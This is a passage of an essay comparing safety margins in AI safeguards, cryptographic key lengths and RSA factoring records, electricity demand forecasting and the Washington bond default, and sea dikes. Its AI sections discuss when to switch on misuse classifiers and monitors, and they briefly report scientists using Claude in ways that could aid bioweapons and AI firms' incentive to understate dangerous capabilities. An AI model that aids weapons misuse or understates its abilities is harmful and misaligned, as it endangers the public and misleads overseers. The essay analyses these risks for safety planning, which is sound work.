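| Claude Mythos Preview (threshold probably crossed) | April 2026 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 (treated as above it) | July 2026 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (treated as above it) | September 2026 | 16 |

The July entry comes from Anthropic's own description of Opus 5. If the novice trial's result is taken at face value, models available up to August 2025 didn't need the safeguards, so the safeguards were switched on at least three months early. That lower bound is uncertain because the trial had low statistical power.

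A lead of three to 11 months seems the most reasonable estimate, because a model released between August 2025 and April 2026 may have crossed the threshold without anyone establishing that it had. If effective compute grew 9x a year, a three-month lead is a margin of 1.7x and an 11-month lead is a margin of 7.5x. The 6x buffer that Anthropic abandoned in 2024 falls within this range.

Over eleven months, 23.7% extra computation equals about 2.6 months of running the model, and 1% equals about three days. The actual total lies somewhere between, since Anthropic improved the classifiers during that period, and is hardly excessive for a safeguard against catastrophe.

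Starting late would have been riskier, partly because good evidence takes a long time to collect. Hong and colleagues published their results on the previous summer's models nine months after Opus 4's release. A developer that waits for a laboratory trial before adding safeguards will always be relying on results about an old model. If Anthropic had waited until April 2026 to introduce its first classifiers, it would have discovered their faults on a model that probably needed them to work.

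Delaying the security half of ASL-3 would be even riskier, because Anthropic can improve a weak classifier later but can't recover stolen weights. Whoever has the weights can keep applying new techniques to the model. If Opus 4 had been stolen, it might have become dangerous long after Anthropic tested it.

People do seem interested in such misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The threshold is about whether models can turn beginners into weapon makers, and a case involving scientists provides little evidence on that question.

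### Where precaution stops

Nobody can prove that a model is harmless, so a rule that requires safeguards whenever there is doubt could justify them on every model, and then justify stronger ones. If the feared harm is large enough, even a tiny chance of it seems to justify any safeguard, however burdensome. Anthropic accepts in a footnote that the doubt might last a long time.

There are signs of this upward drift. Anthropic's current policy calls for wider biological protections once a model reaches the higher threshold for designing new weapons. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 hasn't reached that threshold, but runs the model with "expanded biological safeguards". Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.5* that by November 2025 the company was already preparing for ASL-4 in biology, and that leaving Opus 4.5 at ASL-3 had been "a non-trivial decision".

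The reply is that early safeguards have to be worth their cost, like anything else:

chance that the safeguard is needed × harm it would prevent > cost of running it

If running a safeguard imposes a burden of 1 unit and it would prevent 100 units of harm, switching it on early is worthwhile when the chance that it is needed exceeds 1%. This threshold limits precaution, but it changes with the burden. When Anthropic cut the extra computation from 23.7% to 1%, the chance needed to justify that computation also fell by a factor of about 24. Safeguards with small burdens can therefore sensibly be switched on very early, while one that stops biologists from working needs much better evidence.

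The formula can't settle the argument alone, because nobody knows precisely how large or how likely the harm is. But uncertainty didn't automatically lead to stricter safeguards in 2025. Based on its tests, Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 and ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4. Software safeguards are also easier to scale back than a surplus power plant, as the 85% cut in Fable 5's blocks shows.

Developers are less likely to scale back a precaution once it becomes routine. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold that requires them. It didn't specify what result would persuade it or when it would decide, and in its 2026 policy it promises to maintain or strengthen those protections. Setting a test and a review date would have answered this objection better.

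## Encryption keys and the growth of attackers' computing power

Since the 1970s, cryptographers have set safety margins to allow for growth in attackers' computing power. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret number called a key, and an attacker who knows no better method can try every possible key until one works. Computers keep getting faster, so a key that is safe today may be found while the message still needs to be secret.

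Key length is measured in bits. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so ten added bits multiply it by 1,024. In the rule that a factor of safety F lasts D × log₂F months, log₂F is therefore the number of spare bits. If attackers' computing power doubles every 18 months, each spare bit lasts 18 months.

### A standard with 56 bits

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), whose 56-bit keys allow about 72 quadrillion possibilities. Critics immediately called this too few and sketched a machine that could search them. Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), list the price and expected search time of that machine and its successors. The last column scales each one to find a key a day, assuming that half the money buys half the speed:

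| Machine | Price | Expected search time | Price for one key a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' proposal, 1977 | $20 million | 12 hours | $10 million |
| The same proposal, corrected, 1980 | $50 million | 2 days | $100 million |
| Michael Wiener's design, 1993 | $1 million | 3.5 hours | $146,000 |
| Machine actually built, 1998 | $130,000 | 112 hours | $607,000 |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built the 1998 machine, which found its first key in 56 hours. The machine was about 24 times slower than one would predict from the 1980 figures and an 18-month doubling time, apparently because it was a small project. A bigger budget would have bought disproportionately more speed.

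The critics' first estimate was too low by a factor of ten. With computing power doubling every 18 months, that error shifts the date when DES would become unsafe by only about five years. By either estimate, DES was going to become unsafe while many systems that used it were still in service.

Outsiders also couldn't tell when DES had become unsafe. After Wiener presented his design for a DES-cracking machine at a conference, someone offered him a similar machine that was already five years old, for 85% of the price. Lenstra and Verheul tell this as an entertaining story, but they do think unpublished attacks are many years ahead of published ones.

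### Seventy-five bits for the present and ninety for twenty years

In January 1996, Blaze, Diffie and five other cryptographers and computer scientists worked out how long an encryption key should be, based on what attackers could afford (*Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*). A custom chip costing $10 could test 200 million DES keys a second. A company that spent $10 million on these chips would find a DES key in about six minutes, at a cost of $38 a key if it kept them busy for three years.

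A 75-bit key has 19 more bits than a DES key, so breaking it takes about 524,000 times as much work and costs roughly $19 million. Even an intelligence agency with a $300 million machine would need about 70 days to break one. Blaze and colleagues considered that key length adequate for 1996.

They also wanted messages encrypted in 1996 to be safe in 2016, because standards stay in use for decades and some secrets have to last as long. Twenty years is 240 months, and 240 / 18 is 13.3 doublings, which they rounded up to 14 bits. Adding 14 to 75 gives 89, and they recommended 90. Other doubling times would have given these results:

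| Attackers' power doubles every | Extra bits for 20 years | Key length |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 10 | 85 |
| 18 months | 14 | 89 |
| 12 months | 20 | 95 |
| 6.5 months | 37 | 112 |

The last row uses the long-run doubling time of AI time horizons. Even at that rate of growth, a 128-bit key would have been long enough. Blaze and colleagues note that encrypting with 128 bits typically takes little more computing than encrypting with 40, so they advised protecting all data with the strongest encryption that any of it needed.

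The biggest difference between encryption and AI safety measures is how easily a wide safety margin can be added. A cryptographer who is unsure how fast attackers' computing power will grow can assume the worst and use a longer key, which takes very little extra computation. Nobody knows how to make a misuse filter or a monitor a thousand times stronger that easily, and a filter with a wide margin also blocks legitimate biologists.

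Designers can't use a larger safety margin if someone forbids it, even when it is easy to add. In the mid-1990s, US export policy generally limited mass-market software to 40-bit keys. Two French students recovered one such key in a few days on their school's idle computers, and Blaze and colleagues calculated that a $400 circuit board could do it in five hours.

### Allowing for better methods of attack

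Blaze and colleagues assumed that attackers would have faster machines but no better method than trying every key. They therefore called their key lengths minimums and wrote that many cryptographers would use keys at least twice as long.

Lenstra and Verheul made the assumptions explicit so that readers could change them. They rejected a fixed factor of safety, such as requiring a key to be a million times harder to break than the largest one broken so far. The million would be arbitrary, and the published record wouldn't show what the best attackers could do. Instead, they asked users to name the last year in which they would have trusted DES. Their own choice was 1982, because the government was supposed to review the standard every five years after 1977. The required length for a cipher like DES is then:

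bits = 56 + (year − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10)

The fraction 12/18 represents computing power per dollar doubling every 18 months, and 1/10 represents attackers' budgets doubling every ten years. The formula gives a minimum key length of 90 bits for 2026. A 128-bit key would be long enough until about 2076.

The formula has no term for better methods of attack. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that if anyone found a faster way to break a cipher of this type, people would stop using it. They couldn't assume the same for RSA, the most widely used system of another type. An RSA user publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor the number into those primes can work out the private key. Mathematicians had been getting better at factoring for 25 years, and Lenstra and Verheul found that this had helped attackers about as much as faster hardware had.

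So for RSA they added a third term for better methods of attack, which by themselves halve the cost of an attack every 18 months. The three terms add up to 12/18 + 1/10 + 12/18, or 1.43 doublings a year, which is one every 8.4 months. Hardware alone would give one every 18 months.

To turn this into a key size, they used the approximate running time of the best published factoring method, the number field sieve:

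work to factor n ∝ exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

Each bit added to an RSA key increases an attacker's work much less than a bit added to the key of a cipher like DES, where every extra bit doubles it. Adding 128 bits to an 896-bit RSA key makes it only about 30 times harder to factor. RSA keys therefore have to be far longer, and the length needed depends heavily on assumptions about factoring methods. For 2026, Lenstra and Verheul recommended at least 2,236 bits. Without the term for better factoring methods, their formula gives only about 1,535.

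They acknowledged that a smooth trend might be the wrong model. In the 1980s, a single new type of attack broke a popular family of encryption systems based on the knapsack problem, and keys of any practical length would not have protected them. They also thought that key length was rarely the weak point, because in their experience nearly all failures came from badly designed protocols or poor passwords. Many networks let users choose a 14-character password but split it into two halves of seven and encrypted them separately, so an attacker could guess each half on its own.

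### The RSA records

In 1977 the inventors of RSA published a 129-digit number as a challenge, with an estimate that factoring it would take quadrillions of years. A team using volunteers' computers factored it in April 1994.

Faster hardware explains only a small part of that error. At one doubling every 18 months, computers would have become about 2,600 times faster over those 17 years, which reduces one quadrillion years to around 400 billion. Sharing the work among a million machines would still leave 400,000 years. Better mathematics explains most of the rest, mainly the quadratic sieve, a factoring method invented after 1977. Another team soon used the newer number field sieve to factor a 130-digit number in a fraction of the computing time. The people who underestimated AI progress could have extended an existing trend, but an estimate based on the best method of 1977 included no trend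 in methods.

Nadia Heninger, a member of a team that set several such records, told SciTechDaily that regular records are "necessary to update cryptographic security parameters and key size recommendations". From 1999 to 2020 the record rose from 512 bits to 829. By the formula above, the work required grew about 37,000-fold, doubling roughly every 16 months. That is about half as fast as Lenstra and Verheul had allowed for, so the keys they recommended were longer than needed to resist the best publicly known attacks, as they intended.

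Two factoring records then fell within 16 days. Early in September 2026, Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number called RSA-260. Scientific American found conflicting accounts of whether AI had helped him. On September 19, Weis (2026) announced in *RSA-896* that he had factored an 896-bit number with Claude, which he had used to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run AI models. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the factoring took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That works out at around 1,100 GPUs, which were otherwise idle, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

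*RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the 829-bit record took about 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of machines over a few months. An 896-bit number is about 6.7 times harder, or 18,000 core-years on the old processors, so each GPU did the work of about 600 of the old cores. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA, attributes the new records to faster engineering, not new mathematics. Lenstra and Verheul had terms for hardware, budgets and methods, but none for the skilled labour of rewriting a complicated program for a different kind of chip, which AI has made much cheaper.

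A 1,024-bit key is about 30 times harder to factor than RSA-896, so factoring one would take about 900 GPU-years. The same 1,100 GPUs would need about ten months, and 11,000 would need about one month. At $2 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $16 million, less than the DES critics' machine of 1977 even before adjusting for inflation. This estimate is rough because the last step of the calculation is hard to divide among many machines. But Lenstra and Verheul warned against counting on that difficulty to last. Anyone still protecting something valuable with a 1,024-bit key should treat it as breakable.

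Attackers may not need to factor the key. Lenstra and Verheul explicitly assumed that breaking RSA was as hard as factoring. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reports a way to forge signatures that is practical against 1,024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of longer keys in some uses. In November, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, made such forgeries cheaper and found a cheaper way to factor, according to Kovacs's *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026).

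Most RSA keys now have at least 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that such a key is 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896, which is a margin of about 35 doublings. At Lenstra and Verheul's rate of one doubling every 8.4 months, that margin would last until about 2051. However, they recommended keys longer than 2,048 bits from 2023, because they allowed for attackers who don't publish their results.

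### Extra rounds in a cipher

A longer key protects only against guessing. To make shortcuts difficult too, a cipher scrambles each block of data several times, and each pass is called a round. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the cipher's safety margin. If the best attack breaks 7 rounds of a 10-round cipher, the margin is 3 rounds.

This margin slows encryption more than a longer key does, because every extra round takes time. In the late 1990s NIST, the US standards agency, held a competition to replace DES, and the finalists had very different margins. Serpent's designers thought 16 rounds would withstand all the attacks known at the time and used 32. Rijndael had only 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and was much faster in software. NIST judged Serpent's margin high and Rijndael's adequate, and in 2001 it adopted Rijndael as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).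 Attacks that are faster than guessing the key still break only about 7 of AES-128's 10 rounds, except for one that breaks all 10 but saves too little work to matter in practice.

In *Too Much Crypto* (2019), the cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson argued that several standard designs could lose many of their rounds without becoming less safe. He proposed these numbers:

| Design | Rounds now | Aumasson's proposal | Approximate gain in speed |
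|---|---|---|---|
| AES with a 128-bit key | 10 | 9 | 1.1x |
| AES with a 256-bit key | 14 | 11 | 1.3x |
| ChaCha20, another cipher | 20 | 8 | 2.5x |
| SHA-3, which computes digital fingerprints of data | 24 | 10 | 2.4x |

Designers had picked the original numbers of rounds when they knew less about their own designs, and security margins differed widely for no good reason. Two decades of research had since produced only small improvements in attacks that were far from practical. Attacks that need 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹²⁰ steps are equally impossible to carry out, and Aumasson thought people were treating such differences as practical risks. In 2020 he and three colleagues released BLAKE3, which has 7 rounds, compared with 10 in its predecessor BLAKE2s.

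One reply is that the savings are usually small. Blaze and colleagues had already pointed out that encryption often accounts for only a small part of a system's computing, so making it 2.5 times faster may barely reduce the total. The speedup matters more for a cheap sensor or a server that encrypts everything it sends.

Another reply is that surviving two decades of public scrutiny doesn't guarantee that a cipher will survive a third. In 2009 cryptographers published a theoretical attack on all 14 rounds of AES with a 256-bit key. It works only if the attacker can see data encrypted under several keys related in a particular way, which well-designed systems don't allow. Even so, Bruce Schneier, who had worked on the 1996 report, suggested doubling the rounds to 28.

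Aumasson was probably right, given the evidence in 2019, that ChaCha20 and SHA-3 use more rounds than they need, since their security margins are large. But his argument depends on attacks continuing to improve slowly, and AI now gives reason to doubt that they will. Adding rounds to AES later would also be difficult because manufacturers build it into processors. It is therefore reasonable to include a few unnecessary rounds in a cipher that has to last for decades.

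### Replacing a cipher on schedule

Besides building in a margin, cryptographers announce when people should stop using a key size. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) collects the official minimums. NIST and France's security agency accept 2,048-bit RSA keys until 2030, while Germany's agency set a minimum of 3,000 bits for 2023 to 2026. According to *Is RSA broken?*, NIST plans to discourage the present forms of RSA from 2030 and forbid them from 2035, mainly because a large quantum computer could easily factor the numbers they rely on. The replacements are called post-quantum cryptography.

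A review date on its own may achieve little. The government reviewed DES repeatedly and renewed it each time. The last renewal came in 1999, a year after the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine had broken DES, although by then the government preferred triple DES, which applies the cipher three times. NIST withdrew DES only in 2005 and allowed new encryption with triple DES until the end of 2023, 25 years after the machine's first success.

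Web browsers have done better. McPherrin (2026), in *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, says the web gave up 1,024-bit keys over a decade ago, well before anyone could publicly show how to break one. But he also found a 512-bit key that Netscape began trusting in March 1999 to vouch for websites. Researchers factored another 512-bit number that August, but Netscape didn't remove the key until 2002.

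The current schedule became outdated in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had independently discovered flaws in some widely used internet encryption while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, and the companies are withholding the details. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main public-key systems, is affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). British officials said there was no immediate threat.

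If Prince is right, nobody outside a small group knows how much of the factor of 35 billion remains. A margin calculated from a trend can disappear when somebody finds a better method, and then how quickly the encryption can be replaced matters more than the length of the key. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years moving to post-quantum cryptography, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Two wealthy companies with advance knowledge can apparently do several years' work in about seven months, but a hospital or a water utility with old equipment probably can't.

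Even a quick replacement comes too late for some data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. If somebody copied an encrypted medical file in 2026 that must stay private until 2050, replacing the cipher in 2027 does not protect that copy. This is why Blaze and colleagues included how long secrets must be kept in their twenty-year figure.

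The new encryption standards may also need to be replaced. Most of them rest on the mathematics of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November, Anthropic shared results about lattice cryptography with a panel of cryptographers, who assessed them in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is a new attack that would need a large quantum computer and, at the sizes now in use, vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impossible. But the attack also means that enlarging these systems in a certain way would add much less security against quantum computers than people had believed. Extra length would then no longer provide a large safety margin for little extra computation, as it did for DES.

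CIRG still recommends continuing the move, at the highest security level each application can support. It also encourages hybrids, which combine two systems based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both, and systems that let operators swap algorithms quickly. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA wants the same flexibility. Designers have to build it in from the start, because a device with its cipher fixed in hardware needs a new chip to change algorithms, while one that accepts signed software updates may need only a download.

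## American electricity demand since the 1970s

A cryptographer can add a large margin with very little extra computation, but an electric utility has to build power plants to add margin. In the early 1970s, American utilities planned for demand to keep growing at about 7% a year. Demand grew at less than half that rate, and customers and investors paid for unneeded plants.

### How a utility decides what to build

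Large amounts of electricity are hard to store, so a utility needs enough plants to meet the year's highest demand, called the peak. It also needs spare plants, because some are always broken or under repair. The reserve margin measures how much is spare:

reserve margin = (capacity − peak demand) / peak demand

Utilities like a reserve margin of about 20%, meaning capacity about 20% above peak demand, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984), part of a report on nuclear power for the US Congress. Capacity includes power the utility has arranged to buy, minus power it has agreed to sell. The margin is a factor of safety of only 1.2, and when a utility orders a plant, it has to apply that margin to its forecast of peak demand for the year the plant will open. In the 1980s, a nuclear plant typically took 10 to 12 years from order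 to opening.

capacity to plan for = today's peak × (1 + growth rate)^years × 1.2

In ten years, demand grows to 1.97 times its starting level at 7% a year and to 1.34 times at 3%. A utility that plans for 7% growth and gets 3% ends up with 46% more capacity than it wanted, and a reserve margin of 76% instead of 20%.

Much smaller errors also matter. Congress's auditors found that the Department of Energy had assumed growth of 3% a year when its own model gave 2.49% as most likely. This raised the department's forecast by more than 80 gigawatts, the output of over 70 large nuclear plants (GAO, *The Department of Energy's Electricity Policy Project*, 1984).

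### Forecasts that fell every year

Planners had good reason to trust the 7% trend. In the 1950s the United Nations forecast world electricity demand by assuming growth of just over 7% a year. According to BNN Bloomberg (2021), the forecast was only 7% too low for 1975 but almost 49% too high for 2000.

US electricity demand grew 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 and 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982. If the earlier rate had continued, demand in 1982 would have been about 47% higher. *NERC summary load forecasts*, a study for the industry's research institute, EPRI, suggests that forecasters didn't foresee the economic slowdown. They also either expected high electricity prices to be temporary or underestimated how much customers would cut back.

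The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) collected the utilities' ten-year forecasts, and NREL, the US renewable energy laboratory, charted the growth rates. The last column below is a rough average of actual growth over the ten years before each forecast, assuming a steady 7.1% up to 1972 and 2.6% afterwards:

| Year of forecast | Yearly growth expected | Average over the previous ten years |
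|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% | 5.3% |
| 1979 | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| 1981 | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 2.6% |

The utilities may not have calculated this average, but their forecasts followed it closely. A forecast based on a ten-year average takes ten years to fully reflect a change. An AI developer that plans by the long-run growth of time horizons since 2019 would be similarly slow to respond to an acceleration.

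For several years utilities treated slow growth as an anomaly and kept building. They had some reason to wait for more evidence, since a recession or a mild summer can lower demand for a year. But most were forecasting with simple trend lines that ignored prices and the economy. Nakamura (1983), in *Electric Load Forecasting*, says such methods had worked well enough until inflation began in the late 1960s.

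Utilities were also slow to notice when demand recovered. *Current utility long-term forecasts of electric demand*, a trade journal article from the mid-1980s, describes how they blamed the weather for a surge in demand and lowered their forecasts again. By then they had a reason to prefer low forecasts, which reduced the pressure from regulators to commit to expensive plants that took a long time to build (Hudson, 1993, *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*).

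Hudson also criticised NERC for overconfidence. In 1992, NERC gave an 80% chance that peak demand would grow between 0.7% and 2.9% a year over the following decade. Only 12 years earlier, it had forecast 4.0%. A forecaster's past errors are often a better guide to the margin needed than the range in its latest forecast.

### What the surplus cost

Utilities ordered more than 200 nuclear plants in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to GAO. Between 1972 and 1983 they cancelled over 100, more than twice the number of coal plants they cancelled. They had spent almost $10 billion, in 1982 dollars, at 26 of the abandoned sites.

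Cancelling plants kept the surplus much smaller than it would have been. Even so, the average reserve margin rose from 21% in 1973 to a peak of about 37%, and was still 33% in 1982. Utilities had 580 GW of capacity that year, roughly 57 GW more than they needed for a 20% margin. That excess equaled the capacity of about 50 large nuclear plants.

The Office of Technology Assessment reports that excess capacity, together with weak finances, also led utilities to neglect maintenance. A survey of 80 GW of coal plants found that the time they were available to run fell by more than 12% between 1970 and 1981. Part of the margin utilities had on paper was therefore unavailable.

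### The Washington default

By 1974, the Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency owned by public utilities in Washington State, had committed to building five nuclear plants. Utilities in the Pacific Northwest expected demand to grow 7% a year in the 1970s, but it grew 4%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983).

The regional forecast was little more than the sum of individual forecasts from over 115 electricity buyers. Financial History (2022) reports that the 1974 forecast put average demand for 1981–82 at 19,199 megawatts. Forecasters lowered this to 17,789 in 1977 and 16,105 in 1981, but actual use was 15,105. The 1974 forecast was 27% too high, and the excess was nearly the output of four 1,100-megawatt plants running nonstop.

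Costs rose even faster than the forecasts fell. The estimate for all five plants rose from $7 billion in the mid-1970s to $24 billion in 1982. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the region's dams, had to pay for most of the first three plants, and its wholesale price rose fourfold between 1979 and 1983. Customers responded by using less electricity than they otherwise would have, so building plants to meet the forecast helped keep demand below it.

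The default concerned only plants 4 and 5. The US securities regulator (SEC, 1988) investigated how the agency had financed them. The agency first estimated that the two plants would cost $2.25 billion. By March 1981 it had raised exactly that much from investors, but plants 4 and 5 were only 16% and 11% complete. Two months later it put the total cost at almost $12 billion and recommended halting construction. It abandoned both plants in January 1982.

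Investors had received misleadingly reassuring information. Managers set "tight but attainable" budgets so that contractors wouldn't treat a higher figure as permission to spend it. The agency calculated that one year's budget had only a 20% chance of being enough. In November 1980, it estimated in an internal review that the five plants would cost $4.4 billion more than budgeted, but it announced an increase of only $1.38 billion. The two main credit rating agencies, which didn't know about the larger estimate, kept their ratings unchanged through all four years of bond sales.

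SEC investigators found that the bond documents similarly replaced each old demand forecast with a new one, without showing that the forecasts kept falling or that actual use was lower still. Seeing the old and new forecasts side by side would have given investors a clear warning. AI developers could give outsiders the same warning by publishing their earlier forecasts of model capability alongside each new one.

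Eighty-eight utilities had signed take-or-pay contracts for plants 4 and 5, agreeing to pay even if the plants never produced power. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that utilities responsible for more than 68% of the agency's share of the costs had lacked the legal authority to sign. The agency then defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest such default in US history. Repaying the bonds with interest would have cost about $7.2 billion, according to Justice Brachtenbach of that court. The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS* reports that bondholders eventually recovered about 10 cents on the dollar.

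SEC staff identify the court rulings as the ultimate cause of the default. The demand forecast probably couldn't have caused it alone, because even unneeded plants would have been easier to pay for at a fifth of the price. But without the forecast there would have been little reason to start plants 4 and 5. GAO found that Bonneville had defended the regional forecast and supported its customers' participation in the two plants.

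### The record of transport forecasts

Forecasters have made similar errors with railways and roads. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005) compared predicted with actual traffic for 210 projects in 14 countries, worth $59 billion. Forecasters had overestimated passenger numbers for nine out of ten rail projects. The average overestimate was 106%, so fewer than half of the expected passengers came.

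Traffic on half of the road projects differed from the forecast by more than 20%, but the errors went in both directions. On average, roads carried slightly more traffic than forecast. Neither kind of forecast became more accurate over the 30 years studied.

*From Nobel Prize to project management* gives two explanations. Planners may be sincerely too optimistic, or they may exaggerate demand to get a project approved. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think political causes matter more for rail than for road. Flyvbjerg recommends reference class forecasting, which starts from the results of similar past projects instead of the details of the new one. If planners expect 100,000 passengers a day on a new railway and their forecast has the average error, about 49,000 will come.

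The study has weaknesses. *Most Public Works Forecasts Off By 100%* (Steins, 2005) notes that only 27 of the projects were railways. Projects with good records may not be typical, and it is also hard to infer people's motives from the size of their errors. Governments tend to build the projects with the highest forecasts, so the forecasts for completed projects would be too high on average even if every planner were honest. This selection effect probably explains part of the rail result. But governments also choose between roads, and road forecasts weren't too high on average, so optimism or exaggeration probably played a part too.

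The Washington agency had a strong incentive to forecast high demand because it needed to sell bonds. AI companies often have an incentive to give low estimates of their models' dangerous abilities.

### Data centres in 2026

Before the AI boom, some grid operators expected demand to stagnate or shrink. New England's grid operator predicted that electricity use would fall by 0.6% a year, according to Utility Dive. In July 2026, Bank of America analysts projected that demand from data centres would exceed utilities' planned additions by more than 100 GW through 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans*).

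Four months later, the risk seemed to be the opposite. The energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned data centres faced new risk after the midterm elections, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to Wilden's *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (2026). Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that labour and equipment shortages and local opposition threaten even projects backed by large technology companies.

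If those 191 GW of data centres ran at full power all year, they would use about 38% as much electricity as the country is expected to generate in 2026. The government forecasts that generation will grow only 1.2% in 2027 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027*, 2026), enough to run about 6 GW of data centres continuously. Growth may speed up again later, but developers can't build everything they have planned within a few years.

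The share that will go unbuilt is hard to estimate, partly because a developer may ask several utilities to supply the same project. Ohio provides one indication. In 2025, its regulator required large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they requested, for up to 12 years, whether or not they used it. Requests then fell by more than half, from about 30 GW to 13 GW, though some of the withdrawn projects may have moved to other states.

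Martucci's *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (2026) reports that such rules, called large-load tariffs, are spreading across the country. Martucci adds that the way utilities make money complicates these efforts. Regulators generally let a utility earn a return on what it builds, so it can profit from a high forecast even if the demand never appears.

A large-load tariff works much like the Washington take-or-pay contracts. It moves the risk of a wrong forecast to the customer who asked for the power, but only if that customer can legally be made to pay and stays solvent. Even then, utilities usually spread the cost of a power plant over 30 to 40 years, so if a data centre closes after a 12-year contract, other customers may have to pay the rest.

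### When there isn't enough

Building too little can do far more harm than building too much. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas increased demand for heating just as the cold disabled power plants and the wells and pipelines that supplied them with gas. The grid's operator cut off as much as 20 GW of demand to keep the grid from collapsing. More than 4 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days. State officials counted 246 deaths, and estimates of the economic loss ranged from $80 billion to $130 billion.

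Utilities had spent nearly $10 billion at the 26 abandoned nuclear sites, or roughly $28 billion in 2021 prices. That figure excludes unneeded plants that utilities finished, but it still suggests that a utility unsure about demand should build for somewhat more than its best guess.

More plants of the same kind might not have prevented the Texas blackouts, because the cold would have disabled many of them too. Planners often treat breakdowns as independent, but the storm raised demand and disabled plants at the same time. Protecting existing plants and gas equipment against cold would have added more usable margin than building many new plants. Texas also had few connections to neighbouring grids. Utilities can keep smaller reserves if they can buy power from each other, but the Office of Technology Assessment warned that reserves could fall dangerously low if every utility relied on buying.

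### Short building times and small units

A utility that can build quickly doesn't have to forecast as far ahead. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, suggest decision analysis, which compares how each plan would turn out under different conditions. The table is a simple version of this analysis for a utility that aims for a 20% reserve margin, using building times the Office of Technology Assessment gave in the 1980s.

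| Plant | Years to build | Excess capacity if the utility expects 7% growth and gets 3% | Result if it expects 3% and gets 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10–12 | 46–58% | 18–24% short of peak demand |
| Coal | 7–8 | 31–36% | 8–12% short of peak demand |
| Gas turbine | 3–4 | 12–16% | 3–7% reserve margin left |

A utility building gas turbines could cover even this large forecasting error with its ordinary reserve. If it built nuclear plants instead, it would need to plan for about 50% more capacity to be safe at the higher growth rate, and most of that extra capacity would stand idle at the lower rate. The comparison leaves out the cost of fuel, which made gas and oil plants expensive to run.

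Small units reduce the margin needed for breakdowns as well. Suppose peak demand is 1,000 megawatts, each unit has a 10% chance of being out of service, and breakdowns are independent. To keep the chance of a shortage at the peak below 1%, the utility needs:

- seven units of 250 megawatts, a reserve margin of 75%
- 14 units of 100 megawatts, a reserve margin of 40%
- 27 units of 50 megawatts, a reserve margin of 35%

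A utility can also add small units one at a time as demand becomes clearer. In the early 1980s, executives told the industry's research institute that they wanted smaller reactors partly for this reason. But large plants are often cheaper per unit of output, and small units provide little protection against an event that disables many plants at once, such as the Texas storm.

Reducing peak demand can cost less than building power plants to meet it. About 91,000 time switches on water heaters could lower the peak by 100 megawatts, at $118 to $218 per kilowatt saved. Nuclear plants then under construction cost between $830 and more than $4,500 per kilowatt. The switches generate no electricity, so they help only with the peak. Some data-centre developers now offer to reduce their demand at peak times so that they can connect to the grid sooner.

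Building time matters even more for AI safety measures, because the load grows much faster. METR's estimates of growth in time horizons range from 3.6x to 17x a year. If a developer plans for the slower rate but growth follows the faster one, the load would be 4.7 times as large as expected by the time a monitor is replaced if replacing it takes a year, and about 1.5 times as large if it takes three months.

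## Dutch sea dikes and the cost of a higher wall

Dutch engineers have to weigh the cost of a higher sea dike against the harm of a flood. After a disastrous flood in 1953, the mathematician David van Dantzig developed a formula for the height beyond which adding another centimetre to a dike costs more than the damage it prevents.

### The flood of 1953

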